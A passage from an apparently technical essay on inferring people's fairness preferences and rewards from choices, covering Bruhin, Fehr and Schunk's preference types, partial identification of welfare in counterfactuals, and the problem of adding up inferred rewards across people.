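*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2016) found more stability. Its utility function puts one weight on the other player's payoff when the person is ahead and another when they are behind, and adds terms for reciprocity. The paper used a finite mixture model, which sorts people into a few types and estimates each type's preferences without specifying them in advance. Three types fitted best. The table shows what each would pay to raise the other player's payoff by a dollar.

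| Type | Share of subjects | When ahead | When behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents |
| Averse to being behind | About 10% | Nothing significant | Would pay 78 cents to lower it by a dollar |

These estimates count against a set that contains only Fehr-Schmidt utilities. With α at zero or above, nobody with such a utility would pay to help someone who is already ahead, so all the rewards in the set would favour refusing to pay 1 unit to give 10 to a richer person. A typical strong altruist would pay up to 1.9 units for this. About 90 per cent of these subjects belonged to a type with a positive weight on the payoffs of people ahead of them.

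Bruhin and colleagues note that Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest found much more inequality aversion in their Dutch sample. That may be because the Dutch study's model ruled out altruism, or because its sample represented the general population while Bruhin and colleagues studied only students.

The giver who kept all 10 units at m = 1 might or might not share at m = 3, and knowing their type would probably settle which. Giving a unit at multiplier m is worthwhile if the person would pay more than 1/m dollars to raise the other's payoff by $1. At m = 1, typical members of all three types keep everything. At m = 3, the threshold falls to 33 cents, so a typical strong altruist shares and typical members of the other two types do not.

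The assignment of people to types was clear-cut and fairly stable over time, while models with two or four types were much less stable. The same subjects also played ten trust games as second movers, and two games where they could reward or punish another player. Their types predicted their behaviour in these games substantially better than demographic and personality variables, and almost as well as separate estimates for each person. The one clear failure was that people averse to being behind repaid trust when the cost was moderate, although their type implied they never would.

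The two studies conflict less than they appear to. It is easier to improve on demographic variables than to predict a person's choice in another game. If separate estimates for each person add almost nothing to the three types, many of the finer differences between individuals may be noise, which would weaken the correlations that Blanco and colleagues looked for.

More recent evidence is also mixed. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe fitted a model to small games in 2025, and it predicted much lower minimum acceptable offers than people demanded in another group's ultimatum experiment. Moving a reward between versions of one game is easier to justify. Blanco and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Andreoni and Miller, in which most people chose consistently across dictator games with different costs of giving. This makes predicting from m = 1 to m = 3 more credible than predicting from an ultimatum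 game to a prisoner's dilemma, although people can be consistent without following the Fehr-Schmidt formula.

A designer can allow for some instability by checking how much β could change before the candidates disagree. For the person who kept everything at m = 1, keeping everything would remain the best policy at m = 0.5 even if β rose by up to 1/6 in the new setting. If the new setting also has m = 1, the margin is zero.

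### Known choices and unknown welfare

Suppose now that the model is correct and every candidate implies the same choice. A sponsor is considering giving another 10 units to the person who kept everything, again with m = 1. The person will keep the extra units too, whatever their β. But their gain in the original Fehr-Schmidt utility is 10(1 − β), which could be anything from 5 to 10. A sponsor who would pay only for a gain of at least 7 needs to know whether β is at most 0.3.

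In their work on counterfactuals, Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that data can determine how people will behave after a change without determining how much better or worse off they will be. The reason is visible in the equations for the person who either keeps or shares. With Boltzmann noise and λ = 1, the values of the states before and after the change are

V = (I − γF_K)⁻¹(r_K − ln p_K)

Ṽ = (I − γF̃_K)⁻¹(H_K r_K + g_K − ln p̃_K)

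where r_K is the unknown reward for keeping, F_K and p_K are its transitions and choice probabilities, H_K and g_K describe the change in rewards, and the tildes mark the new setting. Even if the observer can predict p̃_K, the difference Ṽ − V still depends on r_K unless

H_K = (I − γF̃_K)(I − γF_K)⁻¹

This holds if the change does not alter the reward or the transitions for keeping. It also holds if the change only adds known amounts to the rewards, in which case both behaviour and welfare are predictable.

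By contrast, doubling all the rewards raises welfare by 10.8 for a person who values sharing at 11 and keeping at 10, but by 0.8 for one who values them at 1 and 0, even though the two still behave the same way.

Welfare also depends on whether the noise in people's choices consists of mistakes. Suppose the experimenter removes the offer of 2 for the proposer who offers 0, 2 and 5 with probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, without affecting how responders react to the other offers. If the noise reflects passing influences that people care about, as economists usually assume, losing an option must lower welfare, here by 0.36 units. If the noise consists of mistakes, the proposer gains 0.13 units, because most of the choices that went to the offer of 2 now go to the better offer of 5. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour, so this is another instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's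 problem, but here it affects only the measure of welfare.

### Bounds on welfare

*Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2020) proposes reporting a range for welfare instead of adding assumptions until only one number is left. The ends of the range are the smallest and largest changes in welfare implied by any reward that fits the data and the stated restrictions. If the set of rewards is bounded, every number in between is also possible. For the giver who gets another 10 units, the range is 5 to 10. If this person also shared at m = 3, β would have to be at least 1/4, and the range would shrink to between 5 and 7.5.

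In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the method with another simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. A subsidy cuts its entry cost by 20 per cent. They add restrictions in three stages:

- **Basic:** Staying out pays nothing, entry and fixed costs are not negative, and the researcher knows the firm's variable profits.
- **Costly entry:** The firm loses money in the period when it enters but can expect to recover the entry cost eventually. Profits are also at least as high when demand is high.
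- **Constant scrap value:** The firm gets the same amount for leaving whether demand is high or low.

The table shows the long-run average effects of the subsidy.

| Change in | True value | Basic | With costly entry | With constant scrap value as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of being active | −0.064 | −0.124 to 0 | −0.124 to −0.034 | −0.124 to −0.042 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.088 | −0.174 to 0 | −0.174 to −0.047 | −0.174 to −0.057 |
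| Value of the firm | 0.95 | 0 to 1.82 | 0.45 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

The subsidy makes the firm spend less time in the market, because a firm that can re-enter cheaply is also quicker to leave. Consumers lose and the firm gains. The basic restrictions rule out the opposite result, and the second stage rules out the possibility that the subsidy has no effect.

The third stage reduces the set of possible rewards from a two-dimensional region to a line, but it hardly narrows the ranges. How much each range narrows depends on how far the restriction moves its two extreme cases, so a large reduction in the set of rewards may add little to what we know about welfare.

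The restrictions also test the common shortcut of setting the scrap value to zero. In the simulation, no reward with a zero scrap value is compatible with both the data and the first two stages of restrictions.

### Adding up people's rewards

In the firm example, an analyst could add the consumers' loss to the firm's gain because both are in money. People's inferred rewards have no common unit. Suppose two people must live with the same choice between X and Y:

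| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 |
| Sum with person 1's reward tripled | 3 | 2 |

Y has the higher sum. Tripling person 1's reward changes none of that person's own choices, but it gives X the higher sum. Armstrong and Mindermann call the ambiguity of scale unproblematic because it leaves a person's ranking of options unchanged. The ambiguity is unproblematic for one person with a known ranking, but not for a sum over two people.

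Noisy choices show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, but only relative to that person's noise. Someone with rewards of 1 for X and 0 for the alternative and a λ of 3 chooses X about 95 per cent of the time, and so does someone with rewards of 3 and 0 and a λ of 1. Researchers usually set the scale of the noise to 1, which is harmless when they study one person's behaviour. But if they do this for everyone and add up the estimated rewards, they give more weight to people who choose consistently than to people who are careless or easily distracted.

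Setting each person's best option to one and worst to zero would produce a tie between X and Y, even if one person barely cares and the other cares a great deal. We cannot tell from choices alone whether the tie is right, so whoever adds up the rewards has to decide how to compare people. If both people preferred the same option, the sum would favour it whatever positive scales were used, so no comparison would be necessary.

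With fairness utilities, agreeing on a common scale may still not be enough. Suppose two people have equal payoffs and a policy would give one of them, who is selfish, another 10 units. The other person rejects an ultimatum offer of 3 units out of 10 and accepts 4, so their α is between 3/4 and 2. Under the original Fehr-Schmidt utility, the policy changes the sum of their utilities by 10 − 10α, which could be anywhere from a gain of 2.5 to a loss of 10. Even if the data settled α, someone would have to decide whether one person's dislike of being behind should count against another person's gain.
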